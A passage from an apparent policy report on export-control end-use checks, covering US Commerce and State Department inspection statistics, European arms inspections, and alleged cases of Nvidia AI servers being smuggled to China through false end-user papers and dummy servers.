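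If goods that needed a licence made up about 1.6 per cent of shipments, the same as their share of value, about 149,000 such shipments went to China and Hong Kong over the five years. BIS's 642 verifications would then cover about one in 230 of them, or about one in 70 if we count only goods shipped under a licence. The true share checked could be higher, because controlled goods are often expensive and may account for fewer shipments than their value suggests. It could also be lower, because the United States greatly expanded its controls on chips in October 2022 and because some of BIS's checks are on goods that needed no licence.

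The number of checks can also be compared with the number of licence applications. In 2021 BIS received 1,751 applications to supply Chinese companies on the Entity List, about 28 per cent of all its applications for China, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). That implies roughly 6,250 applications for China in total. BIS selected 84 exports to China and Hong Kong for verification that fiscal year, or 1.3 for every hundred applications. The table lists this ratio with similar ones for other goods and years.

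| Checks | Number of checks | Compared with | Checks per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and Hong Kong, 2020–2024 | 642 | 9,349,553 exports of all kinds | 0.007 |
| China and Hong Kong, 2020–2024 | 642 | About 149,000 exports needing a licence (estimate) | 0.4 |
| China and Hong Kong, 2021 | 84 | About 6,250 licence applications (estimate) | 1.3 |
| Firearms, all countries, 2021–2023 | 310 | 19,026 licence applications | 1.6 |
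| All goods and countries, 2025 | 1,786 | About 30,500 licence applications | 5.9 |

The ratios in the last three rows overstate the share of shipments checked. One licence can cover many shipments, so one check per hundred applications may mean one per thousand deliveries. The firearms row also includes some checks made before a licence was granted. In the last row, BIS counts checks by fiscal year and applications by calendar year, and some of the checks were on goods shipped without a licence.

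BIS could produce a much better figure itself by counting controlled shipments to China and dividing its checks by that number. It could identify those shipments from the codes in customs declarations that show whether goods are travelling under a Commerce licence or an exemption. GAO used the same codes to identify firearms shipments. In May, GAO recommended that BIS work out how many checks would be enough, but BIS refused, arguing that a target would push staff to rush their inspections.

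These ratios don't give the odds that a particular buyer will be checked, because BIS does not choose shipments at random. BIS is more likely to visit a new trading company ordering unusual parts than the ratios suggest, and less likely to visit an established pump factory, so a careful smuggler will try to pass as an established manufacturer.

### Who does the inspecting

BIS prefers to use its export control officers for these checks, because they are stationed abroad and know both American export rules and the business habits of their region. It had 11 of these posts in October 2024. According to GAO's firearms report, the officers carried out only about 55 per cent of BIS's firearms checks in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. Special agents who flew in from the United States did 38 per cent, and American diplomats 7 per cent.

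BIS needed substitutes because its officers were not stationed where the risk of gun trafficking was highest. Their territories excluded most of Africa and the Americas, although those regions accounted for 42 per cent of approved firearms licences. They also excluded 26 of the 36 countries that the US government considered most at risk of diversion or misuse. GAO cites the 2023 assassination of an Ecuadorian presidential candidate with an American gun that had been legally exported to Peru.

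The travelling agents are trained investigators, but they stay for only about two weeks and probably don't know the country. They generally travel between May and September, if BIS has received its budget and can spare the money. They usually can't arrange a trip within the 14 days allowed for a pre-licence check, so BIS may ask a diplomat to do the check as a "favor". Most of the diplomats who did firearms checks worked for the International Trade Administration (ITA), the part of the Commerce Department that helps American companies sell abroad.

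This creates a conflict of interest. Introducing an American gun maker to a foreign distributor counts towards an ITA officer's performance, and the same officer may later have to inspect that distributor. An unfavourable report could end the sales the officer helped to arrange.

ITA officers carried out 14 firearms checks in ten countries, including every firearms check in six of those countries. In 11 of the 14, the officer who did or helped with the check also represented the SHOT Show, an American gun trade fair, and was responsible for recruiting foreign businesses to attend. In two cases the officer registered the companies as delegates to the fair while completing the checks on them. GAO argues that a reasonable person could doubt whether these checks were impartial, though it does not argue that they reached the wrong result. It also found that local embassy employees had done at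 least two checks on their own, contrary to BIS policy. The BIS and ITA officials it interviewed had not known about these checks.

The Commerce Department agreed to GAO's recommendation that it write rules on conflicting duties. GAO's public list still showed the recommendation as open when a lapse in government funding stopped updates. In September 2025, BIS repealed the special restrictions on gun exports to the 36 high-risk countries. Inspections there are now more important because officials previously refused most sales to private buyers before anything shipped.

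Trade-promotion staff do only a small share of BIS's checks overall. In fiscal 2025, export control officers carried out about 88 per cent of its 1,840 checks, which covered all types of goods in 73 countries. Only 54 of the 1,840 were pre-licence checks, so BIS nearly always checked a buyer after the goods had shipped. The annual report does not give the number of officers. If there were still 11, each did nearly 150 checks, or about three a week, while also training foreign companies and working with host governments.

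BIS has grown, but so has its workload. Funded posts in its enforcement arm rose from 171 in 2013 to 247 in 2024, according to GAO's 2025 *Export Controls* report on staffing. Annual checks rose from 1,033 in 2013 to 1,509 in 2023, but licence applications rose by slightly more, so the ratio of checks to applications stayed at about 4 per cent. It reached 6 per cent in 2025, partly because applications fell. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for its staffing needs. Congress has since funded more export control officers, and BIS reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff during 2026.

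### Inspections by European governments

In 2012, Switzerland introduced post-shipment inspections of arms and extended its re-export declaration to cover gifts, such as the Swiss grenades that the United Arab Emirates had passed to Jordan. The timing suggests that the grenades influenced both changes. A new promise about gifts would have been of limited use if Swiss officials could not check whether the buyer still had the weapons.

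Germany followed in 2015, Spain in 2020 and Sweden in 2021. All four countries inspect only the cases they consider especially risky, but they define risk differently. IANSA and IPIS report that Swiss officials can inspect where they see an increased risk that the weapons will reach an undesirable recipient. Spain selects sensitive countries and products. Sweden's export-control agency proposed covering five types of light weapon, and only when the buyer was a state. Germany began with small arms sold to governments. It later announced that it might include other weapons, but it kept to small arms after reviewing its trial, so its inspectors would not check a milling machine at a factory in Izmir.

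A German team usually consists of two BAFA officials and a diplomat from the local embassy, while Swiss teams tend to include a military attaché. Before the weapons leave Germany, the exporter gives BAFA their serial numbers, which the inspectors later compare with the numbers on the weapons they are shown. This is a good test of the promise not to pass weapons on, because a government that has given away its rifles cannot substitute others of the same model. Checking serial numbers reveals much less about how soldiers or police have used the weapons.

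The US Defense Department applies the same method more thoroughly to its most sensitive exports, such as Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. Its officials check the buyer's stock by serial number every year. They can do this because the weapons are valuable, the buyers are governments, and those governments agreed to the visits in advance. The Commerce Department, by contrast, deals with thousands of private companies, many of which bought goods that needed no licence.

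European inspections also depend on the buyer's consent. Germany asks for it in the end-use certificate, while the buyer still needs Germany to approve the export. UN guidance recommends that the exporting state also get written permission before each inspection, and suggests that the two governments can agree on the time and place. A buyer with something to hide would then know when the inspectors were coming and could try to influence which weapons they saw.

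Some buyers refuse inspections. In late 2019 South Africa blocked arms exports to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Oman and Algeria because they would not let South African officials inspect their facilities. The Saudis and Emiratis reportedly said that inspections would violate their sovereignty. A South African trade union also objected, fearing that its members in the arms industry would lose their jobs. In May 2020 South Africa changed its end-use certificate, which now says that officials may verify the goods on site "through diplomatic process". The new wording gives the buyer's government more room to delay or prevent a visit.

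Governments that dislike inspections have proposed delivery verification certificates instead, which are less intrusive because no foreign officials need to visit. But officials told IANSA and IPIS privately that the certificates often come late, and some exporters were still waiting six months after delivery. Even a prompt certificate would not have helped Switzerland, because its grenades reached the original buyer before going elsewhere.

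## What do the checks find, and what follows a bad result?

Roughly three in ten State Department checks on arms exports are unfavourable. When the Commerce Department checked goods at risk of reaching Russia in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, about one check in 18 was unfavourable, and inspectors could not complete another one in seven. Officials pick the cases that worry them, and many bad results mean only that a buyer would not answer, so neither rate measures how often buyers break their promises. After a bad result, Commerce often put suspect companies on its watch list late or not at all. The State Department kept little record of how it dealt with suspected breaches by foreign governments.

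### The State Department's results

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons and military services that American companies sell abroad under the department's licences. Its analysts look for warning signs in applications, check the names against a watch list, and take referrals from other officials. The U.S. Code's *End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services* also directs them towards suspicious cases by tying the programme to standards for identifying high-risk exports.

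A check need not involve a visit. According to a 2023 GAO report, officials in Washington send a cable to the embassy, whose staff write to the buyer's government or the company. The department recommends visiting the site, especially if the company is new, because letters and phone calls may reveal little about its ownership, security or stock-keeping. The embassy reports its findings, and the officials in Washington rate the case favourable or unfavourable. If the embassy could not finish the check for practical reasons that do not reflect on the buyer, the officials can close the case as "no action", as they did with four of 256 cases in 2021.

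According to the National Law Review's *Blue Lantern Report*, the State Department's unfavourable category covers both cases in which the facts contradicted the licence application and cases in which officials could not verify the facts. The Commerce Department would call many of the latter unverified, so the two departments' unfavourable rates are not comparable.

The table gives the results from the State Department's annual reports to Congress, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised them. It has no row for 2023.

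| Fiscal year | Cases closed | Unfavourable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 181 | 101 | 56% (elsewhere "more than 40 percent") |
| 2020 | 181 | 43 | 24% |
| 2021 | 256 | 77 | 30% |
| 2022 | 226 | 67 | 30% |
| 2024 | 341 | 123 | 36% |
| 2025 | More than 350 | About 95 | 27% |

The 2019 figures are unreliable. Both shares in that row come from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export End-Use Checks Continue to Find Problems*, and the total of 181 matches the 2020 total, which may be a coincidence or a mistake. That year the department also stopped counting every licence application that a check could indirectly affect and began counting only those with a direct bearing on the check. This change may explain much of the fall from 585 closed cases in 2018, and it makes earlier rates a poor comparison. Since 2020 the share has moved up and down without a clear trend.

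The next table shows why officials rated cases unfavourable. The figures come from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find More Problems* for 2020 and 2021 and *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* for 2024. A dash marks a reason not listed for that year.

| Reason | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 5 | 29 | 25 | 32 | 55 |
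| Damaging information, or a party judged unreliable | 21 | 47 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Order or receipt of goods not confirmed | 6 | 7 | – | 10 | 20 |
| Existence of the foreign party not confirmed | – | – | – | 1 | 9 |
| No secure storage | 3 | 8 | – | 11 | 5 |
| Party not named on the licence | 10 | 11 | 8 | 22 | – |
| Unauthorised re-export or transfer | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | – |

In 2025 the most common reason for an unfavourable result was refusal to cooperate, which was cited in 55 of roughly 95 unfavourable cases, compared with 32 of 123 the year before. The reasons for 2025 add up to 118, so some cases must have had more than one. A buyer who refuses may be hiding that the goods have been sold, or may object to a foreign embassy asking questions, as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did when South Africa wanted to inspect their facilities. Either way, the officials still do not know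 where the goods are.

Officials seldom find the breach that a re-export clause is meant to prevent. In 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024 they found 13 unauthorised re-exports or transfers in 1,004 closed cases, or 1.3 per cent. Some of those checks took place before anything shipped, so the rate among delivered goods must be higher, and the buyers who refused to cooperate may be hiding more. The department also seems to use "diversion" narrowly. It documented no diversion in 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Rate of Problems Holding Steady*, although it recorded three unauthorised transfers that year.

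The regional rates are too erratic to reveal much about any region. In South and Central Asia the unfavourable share rose from 16.7 per cent in 2024 to 50 per cent in 2025. But only about six of the checks that the department began in 2024 concerned that region, so a single bad result would account for the 16.7 per cent. The type of goods may matter more. Only three of the 36 firearms cases closed in 2022 were unfavourable, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*. That is 8 per cent, compared with 34 per cent of all other cases.

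### The Commerce Department's Russia checks

For dual-use goods, the best evidence comes from the May 2026 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. The auditors reviewed 157 of the 676 end-use checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that BIS had recorded as mainly concerning Russia or Belarus. BIS was already refusing licences to send sensitive goods to those two countries, so its specialists focused on shipments to other places that might be sent on to Russia.

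| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Total | 544 (80.5%) | 38 (5.6%) | 94 (13.9%) | 676 |

Between the two years the number of checks nearly tripled, and the unfavourable share rose from about 1 per cent to 7 per cent. Russian buyers may have turned to third countries after the United States tightened its controls in February 2022, or the specialists may have become better at finding such buyers. Timing may also explain part of the rise, because fiscal year 2022 began in October 2021, almost five months before the new controls. The totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

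BIS told the auditors that almost 20 per cent of the checks were "non-favorable", meaning unfavourable or unverified, and said this showed that the checks were effective. The auditors summarised this reply as saying that nearly 20 per cent had "unfavorable outcomes", but the true figure for unfavourable checks was 5.6 per cent. Anyone quoting a failure rate for end-use checks should first find out whether it includes unverified ones.

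The auditors also interviewed the eight specialists who had chosen the shipments. Most did not say whether they used BIS's written priorities for selecting high-risk cases, and one was not familiar with them. Some checked whether the companies had broken export rules before, while others did not mention doing so consistently. None had carried out a risk assessment for their region or kept a record of why they chose one shipment over another. A senior BIS official compared the search for shipments to check to looking for a needle in a haystack. New specialists without clearance for certain databases worked from spreadsheets colleagues had extracted for them.

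BIS agreed to write better procedures after an audit in 2020, but the guides it produced explained only how to enter data. The lack of guidance affects the statistics as well as enforcement, because if specialists disagree about what looks suspicious, the failure rate can change when the staff change, even if buyers behave as before.

The auditors reviewed all 132 unfavourable and unverified checks and 25 of the favourable ones. In 111 of these 157 cases, the supporting records or the inspector's evidence were missing from BIS's case-management system. The specialists later produced documents for 79 of the 111, but they could find nothing for seven, not even the inspector's trip report. Supervisors had sometimes decided the final rating without seeing photographs, emails or shipping documents that the inspector had collected.

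The audit provides little evidence about whether the 544 favourable ratings were correct. The auditors looked at fewer than one in twenty of them, chosen by judgement rather than at random, and tested whether the paperwork was adequate, not whether the goods were still where the buyer had said.

### What the rates mean

An invented example shows how far the failure rate found by targeted checks can be from the true rate. Suppose an agency is responsible for 10,000 shipments, each to a different buyer, and considers 100 of the buyers suspicious. Of those 100, 30 break their promises, and so do 99 of the other 9,900, or 1 per cent. If inspectors visit only the 100 suspicious buyers, they will report a failure rate of 30 per cent, while the true rate is 129 in 10,000, or 1.3 per cent.

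The same inspectors will have missed 99 of the 129 broken promises, because most of the buyers who broke them looked ordinary. So targeted checks can have a high failure rate even when the overall failure rate is low and most failures go unnoticed. No real agency knows how many broken promises it misses. To estimate that number, officials would also have to visit some buyers at random, and neither department designed its programme to do that.

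A rise in the share of checks with unfavourable results is hard to interpret, because the agency may be choosing its cases better or more buyers may be cheating. BIS rightly says that its Russia checks uncovered some bad buyers, but an unfavourable rate of 20 per cent does not show that the checks reduced diversion. The auditors concluded that BIS had no real way to measure how much the checks improve compliance.

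Individual ratings can also be wrong. A buyer can stage the inspection or sell the goods after a favourable rating, and the check itself may be poor. The State Department's Office of Inspector General observed one check that did not follow the department's guidance, and attributed this partly to the lack of standard training for the diplomats who carry out the checks. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the State Department suspended routine checks there and verified transactions by consulting the Ukrainian embassy in Washington. This was reasonable in wartime, but it relied on the buyer's own government to confirm that the buyer's papers were true.

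Some promises are also harder to check than others. GAO found in 2022 that the Defense Department's monitoring of weapons sold to foreign governments was not designed to detect use for an unauthorised purpose.

An unfavourable rating may have nothing to do with diversion. A buyer could receive one for a weak storeroom lock even if it still has every item it bought. *FAS Obtains Data on Arms Export End-use Monitoring* describes data from the early 2000s, obtained by the Federation of American Scientists, in which unfavourable cases ranged from minor infractions to grey-market transfers to embargoed regimes.

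Unverified results should be counted rather than left out as missing data, because a front company set up to take a few deliveries and vanish would produce one. Some honest companies will also go unverified because they have moved or answer their letters slowly. In one case in the May 2026 audit, a company did not respond to the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the final recipient was supposed to be. That is weaker evidence than finding the goods in Russia, but still a reason not to ship anything else to the company.

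In the Russia checks, the share of buyers with a real problem was probably between 5.6 per cent, if every unverified buyer was honest, and 19.5 per cent, if none was. This range assumes that the inspectors were right about the other buyers, and it applies only to the kind of buyer that BIS chose to check.

### What happens to a company

After an unfavourable check, a BIS specialist is supposed to open an investigative lead, a preliminary inquiry into whether the company broke the law. In seven of the 38 unfavourable Russia cases, nobody had linked the check to a lead. If a result is unfavourable or unverified, the specialist must also put the parties on BIS's internal watch list, which prompts closer screening of any licence application that names them. Exporters do not see this list, so it does not warn a company shipping goods that need no licence.

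BIS told the auditors that a name should go on the watch list within days. Specialists met that standard in 26 of the 94 unverified cases. In another 53 they took at least 60 days, and the slowest entry came 706 days after the check closed. In the remaining 15 they never added the party. They added 19 of the names only after the auditors asked. The worst year was 2022, when only four of 29 entries were on time. BIS blamed the workload at the height of the new sanctions on Russia, which is believable.

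The State Department has its own watch list, which held about 295,000 names in 2025. That year its officials reviewed 173,514 matches between the list and the parties to licence applications. The list includes both banned parties and others that need a closer look, so a match does not establish wrongdoing. If a Blue Lantern check goes badly, the department can refuse the licence, return the application without a decision, add conditions or remove a party from the deal. More serious consequences are less common. In 2022 the department sent seven of its 67 unfavourable cases to its compliance office. For most buyers, a bad check probably means losing one sale and facing more questions about the next.

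BIS also publishes two lists that exporters have to consult. One, the Unverified List, names foreign parties whose legitimacy officials could not confirm through a check. Exporters cannot use a licence exemption to supply a listed party, and before shipping it goods that need no licence, they must get a signed statement of how the party will use them. Part of the remedy for a promise officials cannot verify is therefore another promise from the same buyer, although the listing at least warns every American exporter.

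BIS does not list companies automatically, and it rarely listed any in the Russia cases. Specialists nominated none of the 29 unverified cases from 2022 and eight of the 65 from 2023. They told the auditors that they should have nominated another 19. The Hong Kong company was one that they missed. The inspector had recommended listing it, but nobody followed up, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

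The Entity List is harsher, because BIS often refuses the special licences that exporters need to supply listed parties. Kurland (2024), a senior BIS enforcement official, told the US Senate that most nominations come from the bureau's own enforcement analysts. At that time the list included nearly 800 Chinese parties, more than 900 Russian ones and over 200 third-country parties with ties to Russian evasion.

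The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Export Enforcement Year in Review 2022* describes a new two-step policy for buyers that BIS cannot inspect. BIS puts a party on the Unverified List if its government prevents a check, and later moves it to the Entity List if the obstruction continues. Governments that want their companies to keep their American suppliers therefore have a reason to let the inspectors in.

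Lists work less well against a company that can change its name. A smuggler can register a new firm in a few days, while officials may need months to identify the old one. BIS has tried to get round this by listing addresses. In 2024 it put 16 in Hong Kong and Turkey on the Entity List, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). Shell companies linked to those addresses had allegedly diverted $130 million of controlled goods. An exporter who gets an order from an unknown company at one of the addresses now has a reason to stop.

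Fines take much longer, because a case is generally open for four to five years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in calendar year 2025, but many of them probably concern shipments made around 2020 or earlier. The inspector general planned to examine how BIS punished violations involving Russia and Belarus but had to give up because BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases it had opened. Fines also have little effect on a trading company in Bishkek with no assets in the United States, which has much more to fear from losing its suppliers.

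### When the suspect is a government

The State Department relies on American military staff at its embassies to notice possible breaches by foreign governments that buy weapons directly from the United States. The Defense Department records these incidents in a shared list because the State Department office responsible for investigating them does not systematically track them. The list had 158 incidents in February 2025, according to GAO's September 2025 report on arms transfers. The buyers had reported 15 of them, and American officials had learned of 12 from the news or social media.

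The list is incomplete, and an incident's inclusion doesn't prove a violation. Some incidents may involve nothing worse than poor storage, and GAO found three others that had gone straight to the State Department and were never added to the list. Military staff in four countries said that if they saw a storage door without the required lock, they might ask the buyer to fix it before reporting it. A Defense Department official said staff might not report poorly secured night-vision devices for fear of upsetting relations with the country.

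The State Department often did not clearly record what it had decided. Of the 105 incidents marked as closed, 43 had no information about the department's findings and another 30 had no clear finding, so the list showed how the investigation had ended in only 32. Of the 53 open incidents, 23 had reached the department more than three years earlier.

Some of the neglected cases were serious. In April 2022 the department received a report that an adversary had obtained American weapons, including an anti-tank missile whose serial number was on the list. The case was marked closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO he had not investigated it. Another official could not remember a February 2020 report that an American military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation. That case was still open five years later.

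The State Department has reported three violations to Congress since 2019. One involved poor security for American equipment, and the other two involved American vehicles that a hostile armed group was using in one country. The law requires the department to report a substantial violation that "may have occurred", but officials said they usually wait until they have confirmed one. The law also requires an immediate report of any unauthorised transfer, yet the department took 30 weeks to decide on and report one of the vehicle cases. Officials could not confirm that they had told Congress about five other apparently unauthorised transfers.

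For almost all the remaining incidents, the department could not show that it had considered whether to report them. Its officials had no written procedure for making that decision and searched old emails when GAO asked for records. The department could document its findings or actions for only two of the 12 incidents GAO chose for closer study.

While those 12 incidents were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved. The sales may still have been justified, because an open investigation is not a finding of guilt and the United States may have had good reasons to go ahead. But a breach can hardly affect the next sale if the people approving it don't know about it. Military staff at one embassy had heard nothing about the incidents in their country and assumed that the State Department had found no violations.

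A confirmed breach can have consequences. After one unauthorised transfer, the department paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. When another country moved American fighter jets to bases that the United States had not approved, the department confirmed a security violation and wrote to that country's government. In September 2025, the department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including that it record its findings and share them with the embassies. Before the United States sells a country new weapons, embassy staff have to judge whether it can keep them safe.

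## What does the smuggling of AI chips show about end-use assurances?

Prosecutors allege that smugglers used false end-use papers to divert $510 million of AI servers to China within a few weeks in 2025. In another case, staff at a server maker grew suspicious of a $170 million order, and the buyer never got the servers, although he had signed the certification the seller wanted. If the allegations are true, the papers were worthless in both cases, and the outcomes differed because the people with doubts could stop the sale only in the second.

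The goods are servers built around graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia designs the GPUs in these cases, and companies such as Supermicro build them into servers. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. But servers bound for Malaysia or Singapore did not need an American licence at the time of one of the alleged schemes, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A rule announced in November 2026 changes this for most buyers there. When a sale needs no licence, no licensing officer reads the buyer's assurance, and the seller's own compliance staff must judge it.

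### The servers that Company-1 bought

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men over servers sold to a firm in Southeast Asia that the indictment calls "Company-1". The manufacturer that sold the servers, also unnamed in the indictment, is widely believed to be Supermicro. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the manufacturer, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

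Prosecutors say the scheme worked as follows. Liaw and Chang knew brokers with customers in China and told executives at Company-1 which servers to order. The defendants and the executives prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user, so that the manufacturer would approve the sales. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company there repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

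The most commonly quoted figure, about $2.5 billion, is the value of the servers Company-1 bought this way in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants ended up in China, so the total value sent there may be well over $1 billion.

According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the manufacturer's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as the orders grew. Allegedly, Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted, and Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. As with the thousands of Bulgarian rockets supposedly meant for Togo, the quantity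 was the best clue. A company can forge a lease more easily than it can build a data centre, and an auditor could have asked to see the machines running.

In August 2025 the manufacturer's auditors went to inspect the servers. The conspirators had allegedly filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of non-working physical copies. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. EconoTimes adds that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

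Even a genuine count of 2,107 servers might have raised questions. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Company-1's purchases contained about 80,000 chips, or about 10,000 servers if each held eight, as servers of this type commonly do. The count may have covered only some of the sites, but the auditors should have wanted to know where the other 8,000 or so servers were.

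The Commerce Department sent its own inspector in December 2025. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies for the visit by loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing this. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at a law firm representing Company-1 and answered the officer's questions. The Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection, and does not say that it fooled the officer.

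Both inspections came too late to stop the $510 million worth of servers that left in the spring. The manufacturer's audit took place about three months after they had gone, and the government's check about seven months after. Comparing serial numbers works well for rifles but badly if the inspector reads the number off a sticker.

### What Sun admitted

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the government and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The March indictment had charged him with only the first three.

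His plea establishes only his own guilt, so prosecutors will still have to prove what each of the other two men did if they go to trial. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large, so an American court may never hear his side.

According to EconoTimes, Sun's plea agreement dates from 12 November and requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027, four months after Liaw's court date, so he has a strong reason to help the prosecution. Liaw's lawyers will probably point this out if he testifies.

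The evidence for the dummy servers is the strongest in the case. Prosecutors have published photographs of the dummies and stills of the men relabelling them, and one of those men has now admitted the conspiracy. The evidence about who lifted the compliance holds is untested. If Liaw and Chang lifted the holds, the manufacturer's compliance team was right to doubt the customer and its managers overruled it. If they did not, a customer with false leases and fake machines deceived a large company's compliance team without help from management, which would be worse for anyone who relies on sellers to check their buyers.

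Supermicro has replied that the indictment does not name it as a defendant and that the case has not affected its business operations. It ended its contract with Sun and cut ties with the other two earlier in 2026. The prosecutors' account partly supports the company because it describes the compliance team as a victim of the deception. But Liaw was a co-founder and director, so Supermicro could not easily have built a compliance system that was safe from him.

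### An order that the seller questioned

The men in the Thailand case allegedly tried much the same scheme and failed. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a complaint filed in Atlanta in March 2026 against Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. The complaint is only an accusation. Its "Company-1" is a server maker in California that has no stated connection with the buyer called "Company-1" in the Manhattan case.

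In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers from this company for about $170 million, saying he was acting for a firm in Thailand. Six hundred of the servers contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. He signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not going to China or to any other country under the stricter rules. In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

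The seller became suspicious when English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread discussing an upcoming compliance review. Someone at the company replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that American companies could not sell to end users headquartered there. The reply also called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai firm was copied in.

In February the chip manufacturer made its own inquiries and could not verify the end user in Thailand. The sale fell through, most likely because of these doubts. In April English tried the same server maker again, ordering 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company and signing an "End User Certification", but that deal also failed.

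The two certificates took English almost no effort. In a group chat from June 2023, when Kelly said that the seller wanted more details about the company's customers and revenue, English allegedly answered, "I fake these weeks ago." Zheng allegedly warned Kelly not to mention China in a message meant to recruit partners. These messages are good evidence of the men's intent, but at the time the seller had only the forms, the emails and the chip maker's failure to find a real customer.

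Vetting worked here for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. English carelessly included a Chinese contact on an email to the compliance reviewer. A second company with its own reasons for caution also looked at the deal. As far as the complaint shows, nobody senior at the server maker wanted the sale badly enough to push it past the review. Still, the seller gave up substantial revenue by hesitating, since it had already taken $20 million and stood to earn far more.

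After the seller refused their order, the men came back within six months under another company's name, and prosecutors charged them almost two years after that. A more careful group could have taken the same order to a seller that asked fewer questions.

### The gap in Megaspeed's stock

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs, about 50,000 (37 per cent) fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Epoch AI takes the import and inventory figures from investigative reporting by Bloomberg.

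A gap of this size justifies an investigation but does not prove diversion. Megaspeed might have had machines in storage or in transit, or might have sold some lawfully to other companies in the region. One number is also an estimate of imports and the other a count on site, and they may not cover the same dates. Epoch AI therefore uses zero as the lower bound for the amount Megaspeed diverted.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that the company has a complicated set of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Such ties could connect the owners to Chinese buyers, but they are not evidence that any chips went to China.

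According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

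Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is now also investigating whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary was later sent to other countries. Singapore has brought a separate fraud case over server purchases. Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for its restricted GPUs. After the Company-1 case, an audit will be convincing only if an independent party checks that the machines work.

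In late November 2026, recent, restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips were found at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, who has left Megaspeed. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said that a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips had been shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Finding restricted chips in a Chinese data centre is much stronger evidence of diversion than a gap in a stock count, but it does not show who moved the chips or that they were among the 50,000.

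Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 1 December that Megaspeed did not divert chips to China "to the best of my knowledge", and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was doing so. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports his view that Nvidia has complied with every export control. American export law does not excuse deliberate ignorance, so a seller that says it did not believe a customer was smuggling may still have to explain what it did about the warning signs. Nvidia can point out that it stopped selling to Megaspeed in the month of the government's check, more than a year before the matter became a public scandal.

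Prosecutors have not named Company-1, and some readers have wondered whether it is Megaspeed. Epoch AI thinks they are different companies, because Megaspeed's reported suppliers are Nvidia and a server maker called Aivres, not Supermicro. The joint statement on Megaspeed does not mention Company-1 or Supermicro. If they are the same company, any total that adds their chips together might count some twice.

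### How many chips reached China?

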